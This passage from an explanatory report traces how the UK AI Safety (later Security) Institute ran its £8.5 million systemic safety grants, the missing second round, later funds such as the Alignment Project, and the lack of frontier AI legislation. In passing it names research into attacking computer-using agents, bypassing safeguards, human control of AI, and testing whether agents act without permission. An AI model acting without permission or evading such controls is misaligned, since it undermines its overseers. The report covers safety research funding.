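The Institute was slow to carry out the first stage of the scheme, but did so much as Donelan had described it. It chose 20 projects for a first round worth £4 million. The other £4.5 million is harder to trace, and the Institute's website shows no sign that the second round opened.

### The scheme opens under Labour

Labour won the July election, and the new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, opened the scheme on 15 October 2024, 146 days after Donelan had announced it. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, he said his focus was on "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country" to boost growth and improve public services. He said people would first have to trust the technology, and that the grants would help by making AI systems "safe and trustworthy at the point of delivery".

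Donelan had also talked about AI's opportunities, and Kyle's department kept her examples of deepfakes and cyberattacks, so this was mostly a change of emphasis. It could still affect which findings ministers welcomed. A study concluding that hospitals should delay using AI would serve Donelan's aim of protecting society, but would be awkward for a minister who wanted hospitals to adopt it faster.

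In its guidance for applicants, the UK AI Safety Institute asked for studies of how frontier AI might expose weaknesses in society, and for tests of possible remedies. It wanted proposals to be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable". The guidance hardly reflected Kyle's priorities, and the institute did not ask whether proposals would speed up adoption.

The October documents also gave some funding details that the government had left open in May. Each first-round grant would provide up to £200,000 for 12 months of work. The second round would be funded from the same £8.5 million, with the remaining money available "in due course".

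### Over 300 applications for 20 grants

The UK AI Safety Institute expected so many applications that it warned researchers it might choose the shortlist partly at random. It received more than 300. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers narrowed them to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber-security company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist, and the Institute made the final choice, accepting fewer than 7% of applications.

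The timetable slipped again. In its official call, *Systemic Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute told researchers to be ready to start on 5 February 2025. The Institute named the winners on 3 April, according to the AI Security Institute's list of blog posts, *Updates on AISI's work*. This was more than ten months after the Seoul summit. Some projects may have begun before then.

The partners had also changed. In May the government had named UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, but in October it named only two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which ran the review process. Three Turing Institute researchers, Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell, then won one of the grants. The October documents give no reason for the Institute's absence. It may have withdrawn in order to apply, since it could hardly have helped to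 choose the winners while competing for the money.

The government had also promised to work with AI safety institutes abroad. Applicants could pass up to 30% of a grant to international partners. The winning teams included researchers from McGill University and the Mila institute in Canada and from Queensland University of Technology in Australia. The AI Security Institute did not credit any overseas safety institute in its award notice.

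### What the Institute funded

The Turing Institute's project most closely matches the dangers that ministers described in May 2024. It concerns AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents, and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. Michael Bronstein of Oxford and colleagues in Canada won a grant for work on AI agents that help establish whether information is true. Neither project's title mentions changing how social media platforms operate, the government's one worked example.

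The match is looser for cyberattacks. Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi of Oxford proposed ways to test and certify AI agents that operate a computer for their user. Bibi said in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* that companies already use such agents to send emails and make bank transactions, and that the team would look for ways to attack them. The article is mistaken in calling the grant award notice a national strategy. The project is about the security of AI systems, whereas the AI Safety Institute's example in October was the vulnerability of critical infrastructure to attackers who use AI.

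Several other projects fit the idea of systemic safety well:

- Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham planned a process for investigating AI incidents and learning from them.
- The Health and Safety Executive's research centre, part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, took on the use of AI in high-hazard industries.
- Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree worked on the oversight of language models in clinics.
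- Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London studied what workplaces need in order to counter systemic risks.

A few projects were closer to model-level safety. Teams at Edinburgh and King's College London studied how AI agents compete and cooperate, and Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford set out to build decision-support AI that can handle hard choices. The Institute had asked for work on interacting agents in October, but this mix of projects makes it hard to count the whole £4 million as spending on society's defences.

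The grant terms required researchers to release any software under an open-source licence and to make every reasonable effort to share their findings. The Institute expected the projects to produce insights within 12 months, or by about April 2026. None of the posts listed by the AI Security Institute up to 26 October 2026 presents findings from the 20 projects as a group or assesses the programme. Individual teams may well have published elsewhere, and academic papers often appear long after a grant ends. An assessment would still have been useful as a guide to larger grants.

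### The missing second round

In October 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute told applicants that it expected the results of the first round to guide its decisions in the second. It promised more information on how to apply for the later funding "at a later date".

A version of the AI Security Institute's grants page from about mid-2025 lists the application window as closed and the 20 projects as under way. On that page, the Institute described the programme's objectives in the past tense and did not mention a second round. It did not announce one in its posts over the following year and more either.

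The Institute may have spent the £4.5 million on other grants, or the department may have kept it. At £200,000 each, the money would have paid for another 22 of the 62 shortlisted proposals that were not funded.

One possible replacement is the Challenge Fund, which the Institute opened on 5 March 2025, four weeks before it named the winners of the first scheme. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund's value at £5 million. The fund covered disruption to finance, healthcare and energy, but also the misuse of AI, attempts to bypass safeguards, and human control of AI systems. Researchers at eligible universities and non-profits in any country could apply. In July 2025 the Institute directed people working on AI's risks to society to this fund.

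The Challenge Fund therefore took over part of the second round's purpose, but it was a different scheme. Its grants, of £50,000 to £200,000, were no larger than the seed grants, although the government had promised money for more substantial projects. It also opened too early to draw on the first round's results.

### Whether the £8.5 million was a start

Bennett had called the £8.5 million a good start, provided that it led to a much bigger programme. The Institute did go on to run a much bigger programme, the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025. It funds research into the alignment and control of AI systems, which is mainly model-level safety rather than systemic safety.

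| | Systemic seed grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money | £4 million | £5 million | £27 million by February 2026 |
| Largest grant | £200,000 | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Main subject | AI's effects on society and infrastructure | AI security, including systemic disruption | Alignment and control of AI systems |

The Alignment Project began with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million when new partners joined, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects. The £27 million is more than three times the amount Donelan announced and nearly seven times the first round of systemic safety grants.

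The comparison exaggerates the difference in what British taxpayers spent. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The Institute did not state its own share. AI companies have a reason to pay for alignment research because they can use the results in their products. They have less to gain from paying a hospital or council to prepare for the products' side effects, so government money probably matters more for that work.

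The Institute has also struggled to keep to its plans for alignment grants. In February 2026 it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that the Institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The lack of a second systemic round may therefore reflect a wider difficulty in repeating grant schemes, as well as a preference for alignment.

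Funding for systemic safety research has probably not exceeded the announced £8.5 million so far. The first round accounts for less than half of that amount. Some Challenge Fund money presumably went to similar work, but the Institute would have had to spend nearly all of that fund on systemic safety to make up the difference.

### Research without the promised law

When Kyle opened the grants in October 2024, the UK government also said it had committed to "highly-targeted legislation" for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Bryant had proposed much the same in May, when Labour was in opposition. Labour was therefore offering both research and binding rules, as Bennett had wanted.

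Two years later, the UK still had no such law. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety". It identified ten gaps, including the government's lack of power to demand access to a model, require a company to report incidents or stop a release. Before the Seoul summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for the powers over access and release.

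The Institute still depended on companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but argues that this way of working is under threat.

Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, gave evidence to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hoped the G20 would agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its November 2027 summit, but accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. The government had no timetable for a bill. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", a commitment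 little firmer than Bhatti's assurance two and a half years earlier.

The evidence suggests that the grants were not a substitute for legislation. The sums were too small to satisfy anyone who wanted binding rules, and Labour had presented grants and legislation as complementary. Burnham's stated reason for waiting to legislate was diplomatic. The government also seems to have let the research programme lapse after one round, which it would have had little reason to do if the programme were a substitute.

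The bill that ministers did bring forward, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is closer to Donelan's idea of protecting society than to Bryant's plan for regulating developers. It would impose tougher security rules on providers of essential services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The rules would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The bill had not yet passed when Burnham spoke, and he acknowledged that it did not fully deal with the problems of AI.

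### Societal resilience in 2026

The AI Security Institute still studies AI's effects on society, largely through its own staff. In July 2025, its *Navigating the uncharted* introduced a Societal Resilience Team, which had chosen four priorities: dangerous overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. Political deepfakes and misinformation, which were prominent in May 2024, were not among the four, though the team included AI's effect on public information among the wider subjects it was interested in monitoring.

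In 2026 the Institute published a pilot study of how AI affects workers' productivity and an analysis of what people use AI agents for, based on 177,000 agent tools. It also developed a way to measure how much AI models help with fraud, and agreed to work with Microsoft on subjects including societal resilience.

Most of its posts that year, however, were about testing models and agents, especially whether they could carry out cyberattacks or tended to act without permission. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's home page described its technical work as monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and improving safeguards, alignment and control, and did not list societal resilience. Kyle had already stressed national security and protection from crime when he explained the Institute's new name in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

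Resilience has become more important elsewhere in government, mainly in cyber-security. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan argued for a "whole-society approach". Two government pilots had used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in official systems. The Institute was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents.

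Burnham said a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions showed the need for such work, and that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is nearly 60 times what Donelan announced in Seoul. The government did not say how it would divide the money among the three purposes, or whether any would go to outside researchers.
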